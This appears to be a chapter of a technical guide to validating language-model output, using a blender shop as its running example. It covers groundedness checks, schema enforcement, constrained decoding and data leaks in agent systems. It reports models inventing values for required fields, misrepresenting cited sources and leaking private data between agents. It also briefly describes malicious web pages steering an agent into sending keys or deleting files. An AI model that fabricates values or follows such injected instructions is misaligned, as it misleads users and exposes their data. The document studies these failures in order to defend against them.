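Outside tests give mixed results. In *AI Hallucination Detection Tools*, Ermut tested tools from Weights & Biases and Arize on 100 answers to factual questions, half of them hallucinated, and found accuracies of 91% and 90%. These figures are far above what Blue Guardrails' rivals achieved, but Ermut tested different tools. With only 100 answers, the better tool's true accuracy could easily be 85%.

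MiniCheck's accuracy depends heavily on the material it checks. A table by Anulum, which develops a competing check, lists a balanced accuracy of 77.4% for MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version and about 71.8% for HHEM on a collection of single claims from several datasets. On code, however, both tools flagged nearly every answer. A company choosing a check should therefore test it on its own sources and answers, and compare the results with those of flagging everything and flagging nothing.

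### What happens when software repairs the answer

If a validator edits answers automatically, each false alarm can damage a good one. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth with a system that works in four steps:

1. A fine-tuned Llama-2 model flags answers that seem to contain unsupported text.
2. Software splits each flagged answer into claims.
3. A larger model estimates the probability that the source supports each claim.
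4. The system deletes, replaces or rewrites every claim that scores below 0.5.

The Llama-2 model flagged 916 of the 2,700 answers. RAGTruth's annotators had found unsupported text in 740 of these and marked the other 176 as clean. The system edited 83.5% of those 176 answers.

That figure excludes another 1,581 clean answers that never reached the repair stage. The system edited about 147 of all 1,757 clean answers, or 8.4%. Still, people had found nothing wrong with about one in six of the answers it edited.

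Most of the unnecessary edits came from the model that scored the claims. It ranked the claims well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but annotators had marked unsupported text in only 40% of those it flagged. A much lower threshold of 0.1 would have raised this precision only to 46% and reduced recall from 86% to 79%. These figures exclude about an eighth of the claims, which the researchers couldn't match to the original text.

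The three repair methods differed in how much text they kept. The last three columns give the share of answers in which each judge still found something unsupported:

| Repair | Text kept | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete the claim | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace it with source text | About 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite it | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

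One answer contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while the other two methods kept the prison term. Replacement failed in a restaurant description, where it swapped a claim about the atmosphere for a complaint about the menu, which the table counts as text kept.

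All three judges ranked deletion first, but their scoring rule gave it an advantage. An answer counted as hallucinated if the judge marked anything in it. If a judge marks each claim with probability *q*, independently of the others, then an answer with *n* claims passes with probability

*P*(pass) = (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.05, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time, one with five claims passes 77% of the time, and an empty answer always passes. Deleting claims therefore improves the score even if every deleted claim was correct. If the score is instead the share of claims that are supported, deleting a supported claim can lower it, but a system could still get a perfect score by keeping only one safe sentence.

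Deleting a sentence can also make an accurate answer misleading. Suppose the shop's assistant writes "You can return the blender within 30 days. The jug must be unused." If the system wrongly deletes the second sentence, the first still matches the refund policy, but the customer may send back a used jug and be denied a refund.

A test of automatic repair therefore also needs people to judge whether the edited answers are complete and useful. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure this, and they don't recommend one method over the others.

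### Wrong answers that pass a correct check

A better detector would reduce the errors described so far. It wouldn't help when an answer matches its sources and is still wrong.

#### False and outdated sources

The shop's outdated page about free postage was one example of a false source. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often false sources mislead models that would otherwise answer correctly. They asked each model questions without documents, then asked again with a passage in which they had changed one statement to support a particular wrong answer. They counted how many previously correct answers changed to that wrong answer.

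The models received one of two instructions. The strict version told them to treat the documents as the main authority, even if the documents seemed mistaken. The soft version allowed them to rely on their own knowledge. On one set of trivia questions, the shares of correct answers that became wrong were:

| Systems | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
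| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Seven commercial and other hosted models, average | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four small open models, average | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four models trained to use search, average | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Developers often use instructions similar to the strict one in this test to keep answers grounded. In the test, the strict instruction made models more likely to repeat a false statement, and a groundedness check would have passed those answers. The check would also have flagged correct answers that a model gave from memory instead of following the false passage.

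The soft instruction isn't always better, though. These were trivia questions that the models could already answer, but no model can know a shop's current refund policy from its training. For private or recent facts, it makes more sense to correct the sources. The shop could remove old pages from the search index, give each page an expiry date, and use software to check for contradictions between pages.

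#### Missing passages

Suppose the shop's refund policy gives customers 30 days, but a separate page extends the deadline to 31 January for Christmas presents. In late December, a customer asks about returning a blender bought in November. The search finds only the general policy, and the assistant replies that the deadline has passed. The check passes this reply because the policy fully supports it.

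The check usually receives the same passages as the model, so it cannot detect that one is missing. A developer can run a second search based on the draft answer, for instance for exceptions to the 30-day limit, and check the answer against everything found. This takes extra time and can still miss the page. The search is also worth testing separately, using questions for which someone has identified the necessary pages.

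Missing context is especially risky in medicine. The 2025 paper *Position* argues that answers can be literally accurate to their source documents and still mislead patients, who might have understood the original page differently. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) points out that an answer can match its passage but conflict with known rules about which patients shouldn't take a drug. A text comparison can't catch the conflict unless the rule is among the retrieved passages.

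*MedRAGChecker* also describes a related error that a good check should catch. A passage may report that patients who took a drug did better, without showing that the drug was the cause. An answer that recommends the drug as a treatment goes further than this evidence, but a weak check may pass it because the two texts are so similar.

#### Evidence about the wrong drug

A source can be accurate and relevant but describe a different item from the one the user asked about. Suppose a customer asks how long the motor of the BX-200 blender is guaranteed, and the search returns a page about the BX-300. The assistant replies, "The motor has a five-year guarantee." The page contains that statement, so a check that compares only the reply and the page will pass it.

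*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) examines an error in which a user asks a medical assistant about one drug and the answer presents real clinical evidence about another drug as if it applied. In tests designed to provoke this error, the rates for 13 models ranged from 8% to 87%. Models fine-tuned for medicine were no safer, and one made the error in 86.7% of cases.

The error is less common in ordinary use but still frequent enough to matter. In a deployed system, it occurred for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease combinations. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. New drugs may have less published evidence, which would make the search more likely to return studies of similar drugs.

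When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, this error disappeared, but the models invented evidence instead. An ordinary groundedness check has a better chance of catching invented evidence, because no source contains it.

As a remedy, Caruzzo and colleagues tested a check that the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question. Measured against human judgements, the check had a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 98.7%. They report that no existing evaluation framework includes it.

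A careful entailment check should be able to catch some of these errors. For example, a page about the BX-300 doesn't support the sentence "The BX-200's motor has a five-year guarantee". The problem is greatest when the answer doesn't name the product or drug, so the validator should add the name from the question before comparing the claim with the source. Rewriting claims this way made no difference in *MiniCheck*'s tests, but those tests weren't designed to catch this error.

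Searching for the name isn't enough either, because a page comparing the two blenders would contain "BX-200" even if the guarantee applied only to the other model. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls such cases accidental matches and proposes linking each name or other entity in an answer to the specific evidence for it.

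#### Real citations that mislead

Assistants that search the web often cite a page after each statement. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 such citations. They put 11,200 questions from 28 online expert communities to ten models, downloaded the cited pages and had a language model assess each citation in three ways:

| Question | Share of citations that failed |
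|---|---|
| Does the page support the statement? | 30.6% |
| Is this type of page credible enough for the subject? | 27.1% |
| Does the page's purpose suit the question? | 5.1% |

A groundedness check covers only the first row of this table. A personal blog may support a medical claim word for word and still be a poor source for it. At least 22% of all citations supported the statement but failed one of the other tests. That is nearly a third of the citations that a perfect groundedness check would pass.

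Models that represented their sources more accurately also tended to cite worse ones. Claude Haiku misrepresented the source in 12.3% of its citations, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable types of page. For GPT-5, the figures were 42.3% and 8.0%. Ranking models only by how well their statements match their sources would therefore favour some that rely heavily on blogs.

The 30.6% figure is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests, because the researchers could download only 58.3% of the cited pages. They consider their failure rates conservative, since many of the missing pages were forums, which are often unsuitable sources. But some pages may have changed since the model used them, or the researchers' software may have missed some of their text, and either would make a faithful citation look invented. The language model's ratings agreed well with those of human annotators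 on samples of 200, so its judgement is a smaller concern.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, still lists automatic citation checking at scale as an unsolved problem. Improving how systems choose pages may be easier. Seo and colleagues found that differences between providers accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality, and they suspect that the search systems matter more than the language models. For subjects such as medicine and law, a developer could therefore restrict the search to approved sites before the model writes anything.

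## Enforcing and validating output structure

Some of a model's output goes to another program instead of a reader. The blender shop's refund program takes records in JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and stops if a field is missing or has the wrong type. A schema for these records might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{6}$"},
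    "quantity": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
    "price_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
    "refund_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["order", "quantity", "price_cents", "refund_cents"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Suppose the shop owes a customer a refund for one $80 blender on order 482913. The model might write any of these records:

```
A  {"order": "482913", "quantity": 1, "price_cents": 8000, "refund_cents": 80
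B  {"order": "482913", "quantity": "one", "price_cents": 8000, "refund_cents": 8000}
C  {"order": "482913", "quantity": 1, "price_cents": 8000, "refund_cents": 80}
```

| Record | Valid JSON? | Matches the schema? | Correct refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No, the closing brace is missing | – | – |
| B | Yes | No, the quantity is text | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | No, it pays 80 cents |

Record C is the most dangerous of the three because it passes a schema check. Errors of this kind are common. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting records from ordinary text, scanned pages and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values and 46.9% of its complete records were correct. The best model got 83.0% of the values right on ordinary text and 23.7% on meeting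 transcripts. Some of these errors would be harmless in practice because the scoring is strict. For example, "United States" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "American". *LLMStructBench* (2026), which uses everyday emails, and *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), which covers business processes, also measure validity and accuracy separately.

### Repair and retry

The simplest approach is to let the model write freely, validate the result and then handle any failure. A rule can repair record B by changing "one" to 1. A rule can also add the missing brace to record A, but this turns it into record C. The model had probably stopped partway through writing 8000, and the missing brace was the only sign of this. Rules are safer for removing stray text around a record than for completing one that ended early.

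A second model can also repair malformed output. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 3 Haiku to reformat outputs that failed to parse, which raised scores for JSON and YAML.

The other option is to run the model again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of failing, three attempts all fail with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 125 times per million requests.

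The attempts usually aren't independent, because the cause of the failure is often in the input. If a customer gives an order number in an old format with letters, for example, every attempt will run into the same problem. Suppose 90% of requests never fail and the other 10% fail half the time. The overall failure rate is still 5%, but three attempts all fail for 0.10 × 0.5³ = 1.25% of requests, or 12,500 per million. This is a hundred times the independent estimate of 0.05³. In general, if *q* is the failure probability of a particular request, three attempts all fail at a rate equal to the average of *q*³, which is higher than the cube of the average *q* unless every request is equally likely to fail.

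In Tam and colleagues' tests, parsing failures clustered by task and format. Claude 3 Haiku's JSON failed to parse on 60% of school maths problems and none of the sports questions, while its YAML failed on none of the maths problems and 87% of medical diagnoses. Such clustering makes retrying less useful, especially if the model always picks the most likely token, because the same prompt will then usually produce the same output. Including the validation error in the new prompt at least changes the input.

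A developer can avoid the independence assumption by measuring how many requests succeed within three attempts. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends tracking validity both on the first attempt and within *k* attempts. Retries cost money and can add seconds or minutes of delay, according to JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*. They don't help with record C, which never triggers a retry.

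### Constrained decoding step by step

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. It works as follows:

1. Before generation, software converts the schema into a grammar or an automaton. An automaton is a set of states, with rules for which characters can follow each one.
2. After each token, the software updates the state, for example to "at the start of the quantity".
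3. It works out which tokens in the model's vocabulary could come next.
4. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. This is called masking.
5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

Suppose the model has written `{"order": "482913", "quantity": ` and gives these probabilities for the next token:

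| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (the start of "one") | 0.55 | No | 0 |
| `1` | 0.36 | Yes | 0.36 ÷ 0.40 = 0.90 |
| `null` | 0.05 | No | 0 |
| `2` | 0.04 | Yes | 0.04 ÷ 0.40 = 0.10 |

The permitted tokens have a total probability *Z* of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, and each permitted token *t* gets a new probability of

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) ÷ *Z*.

Record B is now impossible. But the probability of the wrong quantity, 2, has also risen, from 4% to 10%.

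Because masking looks only one token ahead, it can push the model towards an answer it would rarely have given. Suppose another field allows only "approve" and "refer". The model starts with `approve` 90% of the time, but in 99% of those cases it would continue with "partially". The mask blocks that word, so 90% of the records approve a full refund. Without the mask, the model would have written a plain "approve" only 0.9% of the time and "refer" 10% of the time. Sampling complete valid answers in proportion to these probabilities would produce "refer" 92% of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.109). *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that exact sampling of this kind is intractable, so researchers have developed approximations.

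#### Tokens and characters

Schemas describe characters, but models generate tokens, which often contain several characters. A token might hold the last digit of a quantity and the comma after it, so the software has to test the token's full text against the automaton. Doing this for the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. XGrammar, a widely used open-source engine, computes most of the results in advance and, during generation, checks only the tokens whose validity depends on earlier text.

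A mask can also interfere with how a model normally writes numbers. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model would write "89,000", but the mask blocks the comma and the model writes "890000" instead of "89000".

#### Truncated output

Constrained decoding ensures that the text so far could still become a valid record, but it can't guarantee that the model will finish the record before reaching its output limit. Record A is therefore still possible, and a validator should check why generation stopped before attempting any repair.

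### Refusals and required fields

Suppose a customer asks for a refund without giving an order number. The schema requires a six-digit order number, so any complete record produced under constrained decoding will contain one. If the model invents the number, it could match somebody else's order.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often required fields lead models to invent values. In one test, 13 models received a social-media post with its number of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies. The prompt asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of its prose answers and in all 40 answers when the prompt required a JSON sentiment field. When the JSON also allowed "insufficient evidence" or null, GPT-5.5 never made up a reaction.

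That option didn't help most of the other models. All nine open-weight models still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of cases. Usman then used constrained decoding on five of them and allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value for sentiment, but none of the five ever returned it for that field. An explicit instruction not to infer sentiment also made no difference for four of the six models tested with required fields.

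The type of field can also affect whether a model invents a value. In a test on support tickets without a transcript of the call, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment 20 times out of 20 but never invented a quotation. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quote was available, while the sentiment field accepted only a fixed list of values.

Some models refused instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 40 social-media requests by explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. These explanations are honest, but the receiving program would treat them as malformed records, and constrained decoding would have prevented them. On the support tickets, Claude Opus 4.8 returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A schema can allow this as an alternative to the normal record, so that a model can refuse with valid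 output. For the shop, this record could list the missing fields, and the shop's software could then ask the customer for the order number.

Default values can hide missing information. A prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting records from images, tells models to fill required text fields with "#" characters when the information is missing, and to fill required fields that have a fixed list of options with the first permitted value. If "faulty" came first in the shop's list of refund reasons, every missing reason would look like a genuine report of a fault.

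Two benchmarks, both called *ExtractBench*, score missing values more carefully. The February 2026 *ExtractBench* distinguishes omitted values from invented ones, because omissions lose information while inventions add false information. The July 2026 *ExtractBench* credits a null when the source has no value, and penalises an invented value in both precision and recall. For text fields, a groundedness check could also compare each value with the conversation.

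### Which schemas the engines support

JSON Schema has many features, and no engine in Geng and colleagues' tests supported all of them. They collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six constrained-decoding systems. The table gives the share of schemas for which a system produced a valid record:

| System | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
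| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |

OpenAI's figures are low because its system rejected most of the harder schemas at the start. Nearly all the records it did produce were valid. Outlines often exceeded the test's 40-second time limits. The open-source engines all used the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so their figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark that its own engine leads, so that result is less independent than it looks.

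An engine can also accept a schema and enforce only part of it. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, XGrammar let through at least one invalid record in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one category. Developers should still run an ordinary validator after constrained decoding, especially if the schema uses unusual features.

Constraints can make generation faster or slower, depending on the tool. On the easy GitHub schemas, the model took 15.8 milliseconds per token without constraints, 7.4 with Guidance and 39.8 with Outlines. Guidance saves time when the schema permits only one continuation, such as the field name `"refund_cents"`, because it inserts that text without running the model.

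These figures are from January 2025, and newer work has concentrated on agents, whose tools and schemas can change with every request. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses the parts that different grammars have in common. When each request used 500 random tools from a pool of 1,908, no complete grammar recurred, but 95.6% of the parts did. Preparing a grammar took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar. In full function-calling tests, performance was within 6% of the unconstrained model's.

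### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether requiring a format makes models reason worse. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating asking for a format in the prompt with enforcing it with a mask.

Tam and colleagues started the dispute in August 2024, when they found that several models did worse on reasoning tasks if they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML. Stricter requirements generally did more damage, but JSON often helped on classification tasks. One cause of the losses was field order. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. A schema validator wouldn't detect this, because the order of fields in a JSON object doesn't affect its validity.

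Kurt replied that November in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, which develops structured-generation software. Kurt showed that one of the original JSON prompts told the model to use a tool without naming the tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. With better and more closely matched prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with enforced structure than without it on all three reasoning tasks, for example 77% against 73% on the last-letter puzzle.

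Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced Kurt's result for Llama but not for GPT-4o mini. On a task about tracking swapped objects, GPT-4o mini scored 95.1% in prose and 89.8% with an enforced schema. The gap grew when the prompt included three worked examples, with scores of 92.7% in prose and 65.9% with the schema. In January 2025, Geng and colleagues again found small gains for a Llama model, about three percentage points with Guidance.

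#### The prompt and the mask

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of the mask by keeping the prompt the same and switching only the mask on or off. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models showed almost no loss from the request alone.

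Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a mathematical reason why the mask should do little harm. Suppose the correct answer *Y* is valid under the schema, and the prompt and earlier reasoning stay the same. If *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on are the permitted shares of probability at each step towards *Y*, then

*P*(*Y* with mask) = *P*(*Y* without mask) ÷ (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × …).

*Z* is never greater than 1, so the mask can't make the correct answer less likely. In October 2026 tests on open-weight models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same. Limiting the possible values, for instance to exactly four letters for the last-letter puzzle, helped more than enforcing JSON alone.

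The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. Suppose a model writes "89,000" with probability 0.95, "89000" with 0.03 and "890000" with 0.02. Blocking the comma raises the probability of "89000" from 3% to 60%. But for a program that ignores commas, the mask lowers accuracy from 98% to 60%. The mask also turns format errors that a validator could have caught into errors it can't, since 40% of the outputs are now wrong numbers in a valid format.

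Ray (2026, *The Constraint Tax*) found that enforcing a schema on small models in a set of simple tasks raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. However, the share of all outputs that were valid but had the wrong answer also rose, from 49.5% to 88.9%.

Ray also found that a small Qwen model filled in calendar entries correctly 91.5% of the time when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 48.0% when software enforced the schema. This result is harder to explain. Every output was valid in both versions, so a mask that removed only invalid tokens should have changed almost nothing. Something else must have differed, such as the prompt, the order of the fields or the spacing that the engine allowed. Nearly all the errors were in the duration field, such as a 30-minute meeting booked for 180 minutes, which also suggests a specific fault more than a general loss of reasoning.

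#### Hard problems and long schemas

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that formatting causes trouble mainly when a model is already near its limit. Fan compared three kinds of prompt on difficult competition maths. One asked for step-by-step reasoning, one asked for a detailed analysis in prose, and one asked for the same analysis in JSON:

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
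|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from answers cut off by the output limit. GPT-4o mini's loss remained even with four times the limit.

Lee and colleagues also found that Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on competition maths in JSON than in prose. The likely reason is that their schema had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, whereas Fan's prompt asked for the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. Fan's problems were also harder. A short schema may therefore not hurt a capable model's performance, while a long one can use up the space the model needs to solve the problem.

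Both studies found that reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovers most of the loss. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a second call that reformatted a prose answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens. An earlier method by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) needs only one call. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, and the constraints apply from then on.

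### Checks across fields

Record C passes the schema because each of its values is acceptable separately. A check across fields would catch the error:

refund_cents = quantity × price_cents.

Here 1 × 8000 isn't 80, so the validator rejects the record. JSON Schema can express some conditions, such as requiring a photo if the reason is "faulty", but it can't multiply or add fields. Developers have to write arithmetic checks in ordinary code and run them after the schema check. It's also useful to check that a refund doesn't exceed the original payment and that the return date isn't before the delivery date.

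A record can be consistent and still wrong. If the model had entered both the price and the refund as 80, the multiplication would be correct, but the customer would still get 80 cents. Comparing the price with the shop's order database would catch the error.

Checking extracted items against a total has a similar weakness. Suppose an invoice lists a blender for $80 and a spare jug for $15, with a printed total of $95. If the model misses the jug and calculates the total from its own list, it gets $80 and the check passes. If it copies the printed total, the $15 difference reveals the error. The check is more useful when the total comes from the document than when the model calculates it. It may need to allow for a cent or two of rounding in the tax.

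Retrying after a failed check can produce output that passes the check but is still wrong. If the new prompt only reports that the refund doesn't equal the quantity times the price, the model can make the numbers agree by changing the price to 80. The shop could avoid this by removing the price and the refund from the schema. The model would supply only the order number and quantity, and the refund program would look up the price and calculate the refund.

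## Where in a system the checks run and how they interact

A check on the final answer can come too late, because data may already have left the system by another route. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) lists seven routes. In the blender shop, leaks could look like this:

| Route | Example of a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer | The reply contains another customer's phone number |
| Messages between agents | The support agent forwards an entire old ticket to a refund agent |
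| Arguments of a tool call | A courier booking contains the wrong customer's address |
| Results of a tool call | An order lookup returns a full card number |
| Shared memory | A note about one customer turns up in another's conversation |
| Reasoning and logs | A debugging log stores the shop's access key |
| Files | An exported spreadsheet includes every customer's email address |

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured three of these routes by running five models on 1,000 tasks in which a coordinating agent delegated work to others. Private data that the task didn't require appeared in 27.2% of final answers, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. In one healthcare system, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then wrote a harmless appointment confirmation.

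Overall, 68.9% of runs leaked something through at least one of the three routes, and a check on only the final answers would have missed about 60% of those runs. But these figures use a strict definition of a leak, which counts any unnecessary detail that one agent sends another, even if nobody outside the company sees it.

Developers usually have to set up checks on the other routes separately. OpenAI offers one kind of guardrail for an agent's final output and another for its tool calls. The personal-data check in the ready-made agent described in OpenAI's *Quickstart* covers only the agent's input and final output. Amazon's filter skips tool-call arguments, but LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, can optionally send them to the filter as text, according to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*.

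A system can also check data just before an agent sends it anywhere. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) describes a system that keeps a list of the information an agent has read and audits each outgoing action. The check also needs the recipient's identity. According to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, only messages between agents and reads from shared memory identify a recipient. For a courier booking, the shop's own software would have to supply the recipient's identity.

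### Personal data in reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show this text to users or store it. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested how often this reasoning repeats personal data. They gave six models an invented detail, such as an email address, and then asked for it, either directly or with an instruction to reason step by step. They repeated this 100 times for each of 11 types of data.

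The detail appeared in 52.3% of outputs without step-by-step reasoning and 86.3% of outputs with it. For email addresses, the rate for Llama 3.3 rose from 1% to 100%. Some of the increase may come from the prompt's wording, because the step-by-step prompt also required a final answer in a fixed format. The counts include both the reasoning and the answer, so they don't show how many leaks a check on the answer alone would have missed.

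Ahrend and colleagues then tested five detectors on the step-by-step outputs. One of their measures is a risk-weighted F1 score, in which phone numbers count three times as much as names, and card and Social Security numbers count nine times as much as names.

| Detector | Recall | F1, all types equal | F1, weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Simple classifier based on word frequencies | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
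| GLiNER2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as a judge | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as a judge | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Claude Opus found the most personal data overall, while GLiNER2 did better on the most sensitive types. The rules had no patterns for names, sex, job titles or companies, which limited their recall.

Results also varied with the model that wrote the text. Claude Opus had a weighted F1 above 0.99 on outputs from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.26 on those from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning disguises personal data, but this is hard to reconcile with their method, which counted only exact copies. The small number of serious leaks is a likelier cause, because card numbers make up about a quarter of the weighted score and DeepSeek-R1 revealed a card number in only one of 100 runs.

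The shop can avoid most of this risk by not showing or storing the reasoning. If the shop needs the reasoning for debugging, it should redact it before saving.

### Credentials printed into a model's context

Agents can use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that other people have written. Programmers often make a script print values while they test it. When an agent runs the script, its framework copies all of the script's output into the model's context. If that output includes an access key, the model can repeat the key to a user, or a malicious web page can cause the model to send it elsewhere.

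Two studies from 2026 measured how common this is, with very different results. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* examined 17,022 skills from one marketplace. The researchers ran suspicious skills with fake credentials and reviewed the output. They found 520 skills with a credential leak, and in 352 of them (2.1% of all those examined) credentials appeared in logs, debugging output or similar text. One skill for Google's office software printed the user's access tokens every time it ran.

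Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, analysed the code of all 48,682 skills in another marketplace, ClawHub:

| Group | Flagged skills | Reviewed | Real leaks found | Share of reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential-related text near the print command | 433 | 433 | 22 | 5.1% |
| No such text nearby | 2,075 | 100 | 6 | 6% |

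Most of the false alarms in the first group were host names, file paths, names of credentials or partly masked values. If the sample of 100 is typical, the second group contains about 125 more leaks, though the true number could be from about 60 to 260. The two groups had almost the same share of real leaks, so the text near the print command did not help find them. In five of the six leaks from the second group, the code read the credential in a different function or file.

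Even with the estimated 125, only about 0.3% of ClawHub's skills print credentials, a seventh of the rate in the other study. The marketplaces may differ. Running a skill can also reveal secrets that don't appear in its code, and Li and colleagues counted only real secret values that a skill prints.

When a language model judged the 433 cases, 81% to 89% of its flags were correct, but it missed five or six of the 22 leaks, so it wasn't a full replacement for human review.

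### Keeping credentials away from the model

A credential vault avoids the problem by never giving the model the key. An administrator stores the key with the web address of the service it belongs to. When the model wants to use the service, it names the connection, such as "GitHub". Software outside the model's environment then adds the key to the request, but only if the request goes to the stored address.

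In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's own vault with 16 probes, all of which had the expected security outcome. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that made it had no key. Three services that echo whatever they receive returned no credential, and a request to OpenAI failed because it carried no key.

One connection failed because the vault put the key in the request's header, while the service expected it in the web address; the failure exposed nothing. The test used only 16 probes, which is too few to give a failure rate, and it didn't cover redirects or a compromised destination.

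A vault protects the key but doesn't limit what an agent does with the access. A malicious web page could still cause the agent to delete files on GitHub. The vault also wouldn't have helped with the access key in the blender answer, because someone had typed it into an internal page. The shop would need to replace that key and remove the old one from the page. Scanning outputs is still useful for keys like this, which the company doesn't know are there.

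### When one check breaks another

Checks that work well separately can fail when a system combines them. Suppose the assistant books a courier with this record:

```json
{"order": "482913", "phone": "+12025550142"}
```

The schema requires the phone number to be a plus sign followed by digits, so the record no longer matches if a validator replaces the number with `[PHONE]`. A retry won't help, because the model will write the same number and the validator will mask it again. If the schema check runs before the redaction, the record passes the check, but the redaction then makes it invalid before it reaches the courier's program.

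If a field needs a real value, the validator should compare that value with the customer's account and then pass or block the whole record. LiteLLM also blocks a tool call if its personal-data policy would mask something in the arguments, since rewriting them could produce invalid JSON. It decodes the JSON before scanning because characters in JSON can be written as codes. For example, `\u0040` stands for "@", so a pattern searching the raw text could miss an email address that contains this code.

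Redaction can also confuse a groundedness check. In one design that AWS describes, a company removes sensitive data from its documents before storing them for retrieval. The assistant might then learn a customer's name from the customer's account and use it correctly in an answer, while the retrieved passage contains only a placeholder. Comparing different versions of a text gives these results:

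| Source in the check | Answer in the check | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz approved Ben Morgan's refund. | Ana Ruiz approved Ben Morgan's refund. | Supported |
| [PERSON] approved [PERSON]'s refund. | Ana Ruiz approved Ben Morgan's refund. | Unsupported |
| [PERSON] approved [PERSON]'s refund. | [PERSON] approved [PERSON]'s refund. | Supported |

The second row is a false alarm. Redacting both texts removes it but hides real errors, because the third row would look the same if the model had written that Ben Morgan approved Ana Ruiz's refund. Numbered placeholders solve this if each person has the same number in the source and the answer.

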